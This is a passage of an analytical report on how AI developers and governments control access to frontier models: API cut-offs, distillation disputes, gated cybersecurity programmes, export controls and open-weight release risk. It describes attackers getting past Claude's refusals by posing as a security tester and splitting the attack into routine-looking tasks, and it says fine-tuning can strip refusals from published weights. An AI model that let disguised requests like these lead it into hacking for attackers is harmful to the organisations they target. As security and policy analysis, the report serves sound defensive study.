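In June 2025, Anthropic gave the coding tool Windsurf less than five days' notice before cutting most of its direct access to several Claude models. OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI, and that Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to reserve it for lasting partners. Neither reason concerned safety. The purchase later fell through, and Anthropic restored access after a different company bought Windsurf.

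In September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban on customers in China and certain other countries to any company, wherever it operates, that is more than half owned from those countries. It gave security reasons, saying that such companies could face legal demands to share data with intelligence services, that their work could end up serving the military, and that they could use Claude to advance competing models. The last reason is commercial as well as strategic, though the policy also cost Anthropic some revenue. Because the rule is based on ownership rather than conduct, it also excludes firms that have done nothing wrong.

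OpenAI's dispute over Cursor, another coding tool, mixed safety and rivalry more thoroughly. SpaceX, which had already absorbed Elon Musk's xAI, bought Cursor's parent company in August 2026 for $60 billion. Two weeks later OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying Cursor, proposing 12 November as the end date, and would provide no new models in the meantime. The contract let OpenAI cancel within a limited time after a change of ownership. OpenAI said in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms. It cited a contract that Twitter broke after Musk bought the company, and Musk's admission under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service. It also said that its coming model, Astra, gave it a new level of responsibility for how customers used its technology.

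Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, replied that his company had trusted OpenAI's platform to be "neutral infrastructure". He also said that OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of Cursor's traffic, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. Cursor's users could still have reached the models with their own API keys or through Azure or Bedrock, so the cut-off was a fairly weak safeguard. Anthropic, by contrast, promised more computing power for Claude in Cursor, as Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* noted.

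Instead of cutting off access, OpenAI extended it on 12 November without setting a new cut-off date. On 2 December it announced an agreement to keep its models in the product, by then renamed Grok Build, and to make Astra available to more developers and businesses. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* says the deal includes stronger protections on the use of OpenAI's models and their outputs. The companies did not disclose the financial terms, and Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* says almost nothing is known about the protections. Clubic also relayed unconfirmed guesses from the news site TechCrunch that OpenAI wanted the revenue before selling shares to the public and that SpaceX hoped to rent data centres to OpenAI.

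The new terms may have solved the problem OpenAI described in August, or the business may have come to matter more than the problem. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without seeing the terms, but the episode shows that the power to withdraw a model is useful in negotiations, whatever its effect on safety.

Governments can also cut off access to hosted models. According to Uren, American export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 effectively stopped everyone from using them. Anthropic announced on 30 June 2026 that the government had lifted the controls. If the weights had been published, such controls could not have stopped people from using copies they already had.

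### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in Claude Code, its programming agent. It investigated for ten days and concluded with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labelled GTG-1002, was using the agent to break into other organisations. In November it reported that the group had targeted about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and had broken into a small number of them. It said Claude had done 80 to 90% of the work, while people made only a few important decisions in each operation.

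The group had posed as a security firm doing legitimate tests and split its work into tasks that looked routine. This is the login-page problem on a larger scale. The later review stopped the campaign after the model's training to refuse had failed to do so. Anthropic banned the accounts as it found them, notified the affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

As with the state-linked hackers OpenAI had expelled earlier, hosting helped the company detect the misuse but not prevent it, since the break-ins came before the bans. Almost all the evidence for the case comes from Anthropic, and some outside security researchers complained that its report lacked the technical details they needed to check it.

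The practice continued after one group was banned, and by September 2026 it had spread to every class of attacker Anthropic investigated, according to the company. These attackers included a Russian espionage operator who targeted more than twenty organisations, many of them in Ukraine. Tools that anyone can download now reproduce much of what GTG-1002 used to coordinate its attacks. Anthropic says it disrupted every case it described, but its report covers only the misuse it detected, so readers can't tell from it how much went undetected.

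Anthropic found no malicious hacking through its Fable and Mythos models, which have extra safeguards against it. The safeguards may explain this, or attackers may have found the older models easier to get and good enough.

### Distillation

A rival can acquire some of a hosted model's abilities without access to its weights through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Companies distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, and Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls the technique legitimate in itself. Anthropic objects to competitors who use fraudulent accounts to distil Claude in breach of its terms. It argues that the resulting models are unlikely to keep Claude's safeguards, so dangerous abilities could spread without them. If the rival then publishes its model's weights, as several of the companies Anthropic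 accuses often do, anyone who can run the new model can use abilities that were first offered only through an API.

Anthropic made a series of accusations in 2026, with these figures:

| Accusation | Company | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | About 24,000 for DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax together |
| February | Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Included above |
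| February | MiniMax | Over 13 million | Included above |
| June | Alibaba | 28.8 million, 22 April to 5 June | Over 25,000 |
| September | Alibaba | Over 151 million, May to July | Over 3,500 |
| September | Moonshot | Over 23 million, May to July | 5,380 |
| September | DeepSeek | Over 12 million, in 14 days of July | Not stated |

The two Alibaba periods overlap, so their totals should not be added. Rate limits are a weak defence because the June figures average only about 26 exchanges per account per day, which a busy office worker could easily match. The September figures for Alibaba come to roughly 470 a day, but plenty of ordinary business software sends that many. Anthropic connected those accounts because they all used the same fixed prompt, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026). It therefore caught them by comparing accounts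 with one another, and only after they had collected a great many answers.

Nobody outside Anthropic has been able to check the counts, because only Anthropic can see its records. However, OpenAI has made similar complaints about DeepSeek, and on 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said in a joint warning that Chinese developers had been extracting abilities from leading American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". This gives the accusations more weight, though the agencies may have relied partly on the companies' own data.

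China's Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless. It said distillation was common practice, including among American companies, accused the United States of seeking a monopoly, and threatened countermeasures (Broadband Breakfast, *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation*, 2026). DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to the reporter's questions. In June, Tian Feng, a former research head at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, had told the state-run Global Times that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder" (Chen and Zhang, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, 2026).

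The ministry is right that distillation is common, but this doesn't address the allegation about fraudulent accounts. The complaint of double standards has more merit. Musk admitted that xAI had trained on OpenAI's outputs, and OpenAI has since agreed to supply his company with its best models, while Chinese companies face a joint warning from three security agencies.

It is much less clear how far distillation has helped the accused companies. The number of exchanges doesn't measure how much a company's model improved. Anthropic told American lawmakers that Alibaba's campaign would help Chinese companies reach the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos Preview model sooner. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that because Chinese companies distil American models they "can never get ahead of us". Both claims could be right, since a company that copies another's model may catch up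 quickly but still be unable to overtake it.

Anthropic's September accusations also showed how hosted access can reduce users' privacy. Anthropic said that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly passed some of their customers' questions to Claude and presented the replies as their own. The material Anthropic received included working credentials for a Russian government database and a surveillance query from someone it thought had links to the Chinese military, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*. If the account is accurate, these customers didn't know they were using Claude, yet Anthropic could read what they had written and describe it in public. The monitoring that lets a host catch abuse also lets it read what other users write, unless a contract or the law limits it.

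Uren doubts that the American government can stop distillation. The grey market serves students, programmers and hobbyists as well as AI companies, and some of its middlemen sell records of their customers' conversations to model developers as a sideline. He expects the market to adapt to anything short of an outright ban. He thinks the export controls on Fable and Mythos would probably have worked, but only because they also kept everyone else from using the models.

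## Gated access for selected users

With gated access, a provider finds out who a customer is before deciding what to answer, and can then let approved users do work that it blocks for everyone else. This helps when the provider can't tell from the wording of a question, such as one about a login page, whether a defender or an attacker is asking.

In 2026 developers restricted access to models mainly because of their hacking ability. A model that finds flaws in a web browser helps the browser's maker repair them, but it also helps criminals break in. When tests show that a new model is unusually good at finding such flaws, the developer can give it to defenders first so they can make repairs, then release it more widely once the model has stronger safeguards. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a study by the think tank IAPS, calls this differential access. It works only if the developer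 admits the right users and attackers don't get an equally capable tool in the meantime.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic started the best-known programme of this kind on 7 April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to release the model generally. Two earlier models had already shown signs of danger. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI had rated GPT-5.3-Codex in February as its first model with high cybersecurity capability, and that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 could find previously unknown flaws in working software.

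According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, almost all without human guidance, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of code in the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without catching the flaw. The maintainers had fixed both flaws by the time of the announcement.

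Anthropic named eleven launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. It also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use the model to search for flaws and run penetration tests, which are authorised attacks that show how a real attacker might get in. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. It gave another $4 million to open-source security organisations.

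On 2 June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. It estimated that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also received access. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the first 50 or so partners had by then found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic said the bottleneck had become verifying, disclosing and patching them.

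### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, Anthropic launched two successors to Mythos Preview: Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for vetted partners. Both were the same model with different safeguards. When someone asked Fable 5 for help with certain high-risk work in cybersecurity or biology, filters redirected the request to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model. Approved users of Mythos 5 could get an answer to such requests from the stronger model.

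Anthropic can lift these safeguards one subject at a time. VKTR reported that, at launch, Anthropic planned to give some biomedical researchers a version without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the hacking safeguards. For most other work, the two versions perform alike. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the pair's November 2026 successors and reports that Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% on a test of scientific research. Anthropic attributes such gaps to tasks that trigger Fable's safeguards.

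Anthropic uses one model for both products, so it can sell most of the model's abilities to everyone. But the public product also contains the dangerous abilities. Someone who found a reliable way past Fable 5's filters would have much of what the vetted partners had, or all of it if they stole the weights instead.

Anthropic also gives customers the results of Mythos 5 without letting them instruct the model directly. Since 21 August, business customers have been able to use it to scan their code through Claude Security, a product that returns a list of flaws and suggested repairs. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026) argues that the greatest risk comes from direct access, because a malicious user can steer the model. A customer who receives only a repair has much less opportunity to do so. However, a list of flaws is also useful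 to an attacker, so the product still depends on customers scanning only code they own.

### Trusted Access and Daybreak

OpenAI's broader programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, gave verified defenders a model that refused less often, and in April the company began expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*.

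OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how the programme worked in May. GPT-5.5 refused ordinary users who asked for an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw), even if the flaw was already public. A verified defender could get the exploit to check that a repair worked. If the defender then asked to run it against a live website, GPT-5.5 declined, but a separate model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, wrote the attack and tried it on a practice system. OpenAI offered GPT-5.5-Cyber only to selected defenders of critical infrastructure.

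In August OpenAI reorganised access into two tiers under the name Daybreak. Daybreak Blue removes the outside filters from general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, and Daybreak Red adds models that OpenAI has trained specially for security work. The difference is large. OpenAI tested how often its models would carry out advanced requests, such as combining several flaws into one attack. In OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) the results were:

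| Model and access | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public version | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber with Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the filters made almost no difference to these requests, because the model's training still led it to refuse them. Daybreak Blue is meant for more routine defensive work, but a defender who needs to prove that an attack is possible will get little more help from it than a member of the public would.

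OpenAI's gated models have become more capable as well as more permissive. The company said the first preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber was not meant to be much better at hacking than GPT-5.5. But it says GPT-6 Cyber, introduced on 5 November for a limited number of Daybreak Red customers, beats its flagship GPT-6 Astra on most security tasks even when Astra doesn't refuse. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) relays OpenAI's claim that the model found at least 81 new flaws in the Firefox browser. It also relays two accounts of the model's work on the Linux kernel: CyberScoop described exploits for 948 flaws, while TechCrunch made the weaker claim of patches for 948 potential issues.

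Like Anthropic, OpenAI lets other companies pass on the benefits of its models. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) names 16 partners, including Accenture, IBM, Cisco and Cloudflare, that can use the models on behalf of their customers without giving those customers access.

Google also restricted access at first to Gemini 4 Argon, its flagship of autumn 2026.

### Who gets in, and what they may do

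Anthropic chose the first Glasswing partners itself. Since October it has had a public application process with three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out:

| Tier | Who it is for | What it allows | Users per organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Security staff, infrastructure operators, open-source maintainers, individual researchers | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming flaws | No default limit |
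| Red Team Access | Penetration-testing firms and companies' own attack teams | Developing exploits and authorised attacks | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | Teams that test systems such as power grids, flight systems and bank transfers | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques | Up to 25 |

An individual can apply only for Defense Access and must show a government photo ID, describe the work and, in some cases, take a live selfie. A penetration-testing firm that wants Red Team Access needs evidence such as a recent public credit for finding a flaw or a recognised accreditation. Smaller firms without these can instead show that they have at least two certified testers and provide a redacted report or client reference, if they have been registered for a year. Anthropic aims to answer applications in two days for the lowest tier and two weeks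 for the middle one, though it says demand has lengthened the wait for the middle tier.

Approval covers work on an organisation's own systems, but a firm needs separate permission to serve clients. No tier allows extortion, election interference, denial-of-service attacks or mass destruction of data. Anthropic also normally requires users to let it keep their data so that it can check for misuse. This has excluded most Amazon Bedrock customers, because Bedrock doesn't yet support the human review of suspicious activity that the programme requires.

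An earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, from October, explains why a legitimate organisation might still be rejected. Anthropic considers whether a government could compel the organisation to hand over its access, and is more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. An honest applicant may be unable to meet these criteria because they depend on its country and customers.

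OpenAI uses similar checks, including identity verification, legal declarations and monitoring. Since September it has required individual Daybreak users to log in with a physical security key, because a stolen account would give an unvetted person access.

### The American government's part

In early June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order creating a framework, meant to be voluntary, for the government to examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 and Mythos 5 appeared, the White House issued a directive that barred foreign nationals from using either model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic responded by switching both off for everyone, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). An ordinary account doesn't establish its owner's nationality,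 so blocking only foreign nationals may have been impractical.

On 26 June, the government allowed Anthropic to offer Mythos 5 again to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5 stayed offline, although it had stronger safeguards. This makes some sense if officials cared mainly about who was using the model, since a few vetted organisations are easier to supervise than the public. Alex Stamos, a cybersecurity expert at Stanford, said almost nobody in his industry thought the action against Fable had a factual basis.

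On the same day, OpenAI announced that it would restrict GPT-5.6 Sol to customers approved by the administration, which had requested the limit. About 20 customers had been approved, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). OpenAI accepted the restriction as a temporary step but said it should not become the long-term default. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, objected that appointees were deciding "company by company" without a law, a process or oversight.

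Anthropic announced on 30 June that the government had lifted the export controls, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to the public on 9 July. But in mid-July two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the White House had begun to dictate which companies could use new frontier models. One of them said that the government would have to explicitly approve each partner in future releases to selected partners. The story, republished as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), linked the change to Gold Eagle, a new government clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws.

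A White House official denied that the government approved releases, saying that any testing was voluntary and that companies decided when and how widely to release. This is hard to reconcile with the government's interventions in June, but those interventions don't prove that it had set up a permanent approval system.

The evidence since July suggests that the government has kept a formal role at the top tier, while neither Anthropic nor OpenAI describes one for ordinary defenders. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that Anthropic made Fable 5.1 generally available on 1 September and kept Mythos 5.1 for vetted partners. Anthropic's published rules include the government only in Specialized Access, where Anthropic and the government review every new applicant together. Existing Glasswing members moved into that tier in October without needing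 fresh approval for current models. OpenAI's August account of Daybreak describes the company's own checks and does not mention government approval. Informal pressure could still exist, and outsiders would struggle to detect it.

### How long the head start lasted

Defenders' head start begins when they receive a model and ends when the developer releases it more widely, a rival releases an equivalent, or someone publishes the weights of an equivalent, whichever comes first. For Mythos Preview, 7 April is a reasonable starting date, although many partners had already been using the model for several weeks.

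The first possible end date is OpenAI's release of GPT-5.5 in late April, about 16 days after the Glasswing announcement. The best outside evidence on whether GPT-5.5 was equivalent to Mythos Preview comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. In mid-May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed one range, The Last Ones, in 6 of 10 attempts and another, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. No model had completed Cooling Tower before. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that the newer version outperformed both GPT-5.5 and earlier versions of Mythos.

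GPT-5.5 was therefore weaker than the May version of Mythos. It may have been closer to the version that partners received in April, which was also weaker than the May one. Ten attempts per range is a small sample, and a simulated network doesn't fully match a real one, but the results make 16 days look too short.

Sixty-three days after the announcement, Anthropic itself released Fable 5. Whether that release or GPT-5.5's ended the head start depends on the models' safeguards, because an attacker gains little from a strong model that won't help with attacks. If the safeguards on both hold, the head start continues until attackers can get an equivalent model without them, most obviously through open weights. One candidate is Kimi K3. The open-weight developer Moonshot unveiled it on 17 July, and CNBC reported that it had largely caught up with Fable and GPT-5.6. That comparison concerned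 general performance and does not establish that K3 was as good at hacking.

| Possible end of the head start | Date in 2026 | Days after 7 April | If attackers can evade the safeguards | If the safeguards hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 released | About 23 April | About 16 | Ends here only if GPT-5.5 counts as an equivalent | Continues |
| Fable 5 released | 9 June | 63 | Ends here | Continues |
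| Kimi K3 unveiled | 17 July | 101 | Already over | Ends here at the earliest, if K3 is as good at hacking and its weights are public |

The answer is therefore about nine weeks if the public safeguards are weak and at least fourteen if they are strong. Some evidence supports the longer figure. As of September, Anthropic had detected no malicious hacking through Fable or Mythos, and the public version of GPT-5.6 Sol completed very few of OpenAI's advanced requests. But Anthropic may have missed some misuse, and OpenAI's test doesn't show how the model responds to a patient attacker who disguises requests. Fable 5 was also offline for most of its first three weeks, so attackers had little time to use it in June.

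Gating can also fail before a model's general release. A VKTR headline cited a report that an unauthorised group had gained access to Anthropic's most dangerous model within days of its launch. If the report was correct and the model was Mythos Preview, at least one outside group barely had to wait for access.

Organisations that joined later had less time. Anthropic announced the 150 additional Glasswing members on 2 June, one week before it released Fable 5, and the new members had to meet its security requirements before they could start. Anthropic also said that day that it expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. If Kimi K3 was comparable, at least one company had such a model in a little over six weeks.

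Even fourteen weeks is a short time for repairing software, and a head start protects only the people who finish repairs before it ends. OpenAI's Patch the Planet project, announced in June, looks for flaws in open-source programs and helps maintainers fix them. By early November it had produced 1,885 findings and 661 patches, of which maintainers had accepted 458, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak*. Some findings may not be real flaws, and users must still install the accepted patches. But the figures support Anthropic's view that repair is the slow part.

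### Objections to gating

#### Favouritism

Access to a gated model is a commercial advantage, so whoever grants it can influence which security companies succeed, a point that Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) makes about both developers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, three of Anthropic's launch partners, also sell Claude to their own customers. Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks had early access to Anthropic's Mythos and are also partners in OpenAI's Daybreak, which gives them a lead over smaller competitors.

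One argument for giving selected companies access first is that defenders have to start somewhere, and one repair by Apple or the Linux Foundation protects a very large number of people. This is a good reason to choose the makers of widely used software, but a weaker reason to favour one security vendor over another, since a rival might have used the model just as well. Published criteria help because a company that Anthropic turns down can at least see what it was supposed to prove. However, Anthropic and OpenAI still judge the applications themselves, and both have an interest in keeping large customers happy. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might eventually be better placed to do this work.

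#### Small defenders

A village water utility has no penetration testers and probably can't afford much use of a frontier model. OpenAI responded in September by promising $1 billion for groups such as utilities, local governments, community banks and open-source maintainers. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks* reports that the commitment is credits, access and training rather than cash. That is still useful, but it costs OpenAI less than $1 billion, and a utility also needs someone to install the fixes. Products such as Claude Security may help these users more, because customers don't have to direct the model themselves.

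Independent researchers can get access more easily than might be expected. In a first-hand account in the security newsletter AppSec Santa (2026), Anthropic's filters blocked a researcher in the morning and its verification programme approved them the same afternoon. Some researchers made a more serious complaint to TechCrunch, that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. OpenAI's own 2.0% completion rate supports this complaint for advanced work. Daybreak Red solves the problem for researchers who qualify, but attackers need no approval to use open-weight models.

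#### Foreign users

Foreign defenders have the least secure access. Glasswing had members in more than 15 countries when the June directive barred all foreign nationals from its newest model. When the controls ended, Anthropic restored Mythos 5 for "a set of US organizations" first. The company says it is working with the American government to make more organisations eligible, including abroad. A European power company that wants Specialized Access therefore needs to satisfy a foreign government. The American government understandably cares who receives a powerful hacking tool, but countries share software and its flaws, so leaving foreign systems unrepaired also exposes American companies that depend on them.

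#### Marketing by alarm

Critics also suspect that calling a model too dangerous to release is a good way to advertise it. David Sacks, an investor who advises Trump on technology, said Anthropic's chief executive had come to Washington, announced that he had built a cyber weapon and "got everyone really worried". But Sacks conceded that the claim about the model's abilities was partly true. OpenAI mocked Anthropic's limits before restricting its own cyber model at the end of April, according to a TechCrunch headline that AppSec Santa quotes.

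The charge is weak on the model's abilities, since AISI tested it independently and outside maintainers fixed flaws the model had found. The charge is stronger on timing. On 2 June Anthropic said that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had built safeguards robust enough for a general release, yet it launched Fable 5 to the public seven days later. The company may have been finishing the safeguards when it wrote this, but if so, its warning gave the public a poor idea of how soon the release would come.

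## Open weights that anyone can download

Anthropic can ask a security tester for a photo ID because the tester needs Anthropic's computers to run the model. A developer that publishes its weights gives up this control. People can download the files without explaining why, and the developer usually doesn't learn what they do with them.

### What publication gives away

A law firm that runs its own copy of a model can give it confidential files and fine-tune it on past contracts. Someone else can use fine-tuning to remove the model's refusals. According to *Beyond the Binary*, this takes little money or effort, and well-meaning users can also do it by accident. Small, seemingly harmless changes during fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training, and standard tests often miss the damage. The law firm could therefore make its model less safe without noticing.

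Many people use open models through companies that host them, and these companies can add their own filters and monitoring. Seven such companies offer Meta's Muse Spark Open, according to Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance*. Hosts can look for abusers and ban them, but an abuser with enough hardware can run the model themselves.

### Open source and licence limits

In ordinary software, "open source" means that anyone may read, change and redistribute a program's code. Published weights are more like the finished program, since users can't rebuild the model without the training data and code.

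The French company Mistral published Mistral Large 3 in December 2025 without its training data. Writing for the European Open Source AI Index, Liesenfeld (2025) accused the company of "open-washing" and argued that true performance evaluation and compliance testing are impossible without documented data. This is somewhat overstated, since anyone can test what a published model does. But outsiders can't tell whether the training data included the test questions, or whether the developer had the right to use that data.

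Licences add further limits, and Mistral's have become tighter. Mistral AI's *Mistral 3* announced Large 3 under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that allows almost any use. Its successor, Mistral Large 4, has a modified MIT licence, which is normally just as permissive. Companies can fine-tune it and use it commercially, but anyone offering it to others as a service needs a separate licence from Mistral, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. This protects Mistral from cloud companies that might otherwise sell the same model for less.

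Mistral can probably enforce that term against a cloud company, which is easy to find and has money to lose in a lawsuit. Licences are much less effective against dangerous users, such as criminals or foreign armies. *Beyond the Binary* gives the example of Meta's Llama models, which people allegedly used for Chinese military purposes although the licence prohibited it.

### Downloading is easier than running

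Mistral offered Large 4 through its API as a preview on 6 October 2026 and promised to publish the weights by the end of the month. It published them on Hugging Face on 29 October.

The model has 1.05 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up about 1,050 gigabytes (GB). Many AI processors have 80 GB of memory, so a user would need at least fourteen of them to hold the weights, plus memory for the text that the model is working on. The same calculation applies to Meta's Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters according to CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*, and to Moonshot's Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). Alibaba's Qwen4-35B-A3B, which came out in early December, is far smaller.

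| Model | Parameters | Memory for weights at one byte each | 80 GB processors needed, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen4-35B-A3B | 35 billion | 35 GB | 1 |
| Muse Spark Open | 816 billion | 816 GB | 11 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1.05 trillion | 1,050 GB | 14 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 2,800 GB | 35 |

Mistral Large 4 uses about 52 billion parameters at a time, or 5% of its total. It contains 128 specialised sub-networks, called experts, and each step uses only four of them, plus one that is always on. This makes the model much faster and cheaper to run than its size suggests, but it does not reduce the memory needed, because the next step may require any of the other experts.

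Better hardware and compression reduce the number of processors needed. All the examples in Mistral's documentation use eight, which is enough if each has more than about 131 GB of memory. The weights would fit on seven 80 GB processors if stored at half a byte per parameter, a coarser format that can reduce accuracy. Meta says Muse Spark Open can run on two Apple Mac Studio desktop computers, which can have up to 512 GB of memory each. So a small company can now run a very large model in its own office, although most individuals can't. The expense does little to stop a determined attacker, who can rent processors by the hour or use a smaller model.

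### Marginal risk

How much harm a release does depends partly on what people could already do without it. A model that explains how to pick a lock adds very little if ten websites explain it too. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues (2024) built a method on this idea in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. The harm that a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible is its marginal risk, and they assess it in six steps:

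1. Identify the threat, including who would misuse the model and how.
2. Establish the existing risk, meaning the harm that people can do without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences against that harm.
4. Collect evidence of how much the open models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Judge how easily people could defend themselves against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

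Criminals can already write convincing scam emails by hand or with a hosted chatbot, and email providers already filter out many of them. To show that an open model adds to the risk, a researcher would have to show that it leads to more successful scams, not just that it can write a scam email. The researcher would then have to ask whether better filters could stop those scams.

Kapoor and colleagues found that most earlier studies of the dangers of open models skipped some of these steps. In their own analysis, the marginal risk was low for finding software flaws automatically but considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Models have since become much better at finding software flaws, and that part of the analysis needs to be redone in light of what Mythos Preview found in 2026.

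The method can also mislead when many developers use it in turn. If each new open model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, every release has a low marginal risk, but after twenty releases the public may have a model that nobody would have agreed to publish in one step. To prevent this, developers also need an absolute limit that doesn't move when somebody else publishes a stronger model.

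### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models. Before the release, its researchers tried to estimate how dangerous someone else could make them. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how they fine-tuned gpt-oss, as a skilled attacker might, to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They then compared the altered model with o3, one of OpenAI's hosted models, and with other developers' open models.

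The altered model was less capable than o3, which OpenAI had rated below its high-risk threshold in both areas. Compared with other open models, it might have added a little capability in biology, but it did not substantially advance what was already available. OpenAI treated these results as support for publishing the weights.

By Kapoor and colleagues' standard, the comparison with other open models is the useful one, because an attacker could have downloaded those instead. The comparison with o3 shows only that gpt-oss stayed under OpenAI's own limit. The existence of o3 did not make gpt-oss harmless, because an attacker couldn't fine-tune o3 freely or use it without OpenAI's monitoring. The study examined the model's capabilities in much more depth than society's ability to defend itself. It also rested on the assumption that OpenAI's researchers had done about as well as any real attacker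 would, although attackers can keep trying for years with better methods.

Even so, this is a much better test for open weights than measuring how often the model refuses. Mistral says Large 4 refuses 96.6% of malicious cyberattack requests, which it calls the highest rate measured among open models. That figure is for the model as Mistral published it, but anyone can fine-tune the model to refuse less. Mistral acknowledges that the model could make real attacks easier.

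### How far open models lag behind

A long gap between the best closed models and the best open ones would give defenders time to prepare. Researchers measure the gap by how long open models take to match what closed ones could already do. *Beyond the Binary* cites a 2024 estimate of roughly 5 to 22 months, depending on the task, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. In 2026 Epoch put the overall gap at four months. AISI, the British institute that tested Mythos Preview, found that two Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind on its cyber tasks.

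If a lag of four to seven months also applied to Mythos Preview, an open model would have matched its hacking ability between early August and early November 2026. Kimi K3 came out slightly before then, in mid-July. This is a mild reason to doubt that K3 was as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, and so to think the defenders' head start lasted somewhat longer than the fourteen weeks calculated earlier.

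Neither figure measures how dangerous an open model is. Both summarise performance on a range of tests, and a model can be months behind on most of them but close to the best at one harmful task. The figures also leave out any closed models that developers haven't let outsiders test, so the gap to the true frontier may be larger. And they don't measure how soon harm would follow once an open model catches up. Criminals may need months to learn to use it, or they may already be doing a lot of damage with an older one.

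The lag isn't a fixed fact about technology, either, because it depends on which models developers decide to publish.

### Meta's change of practice

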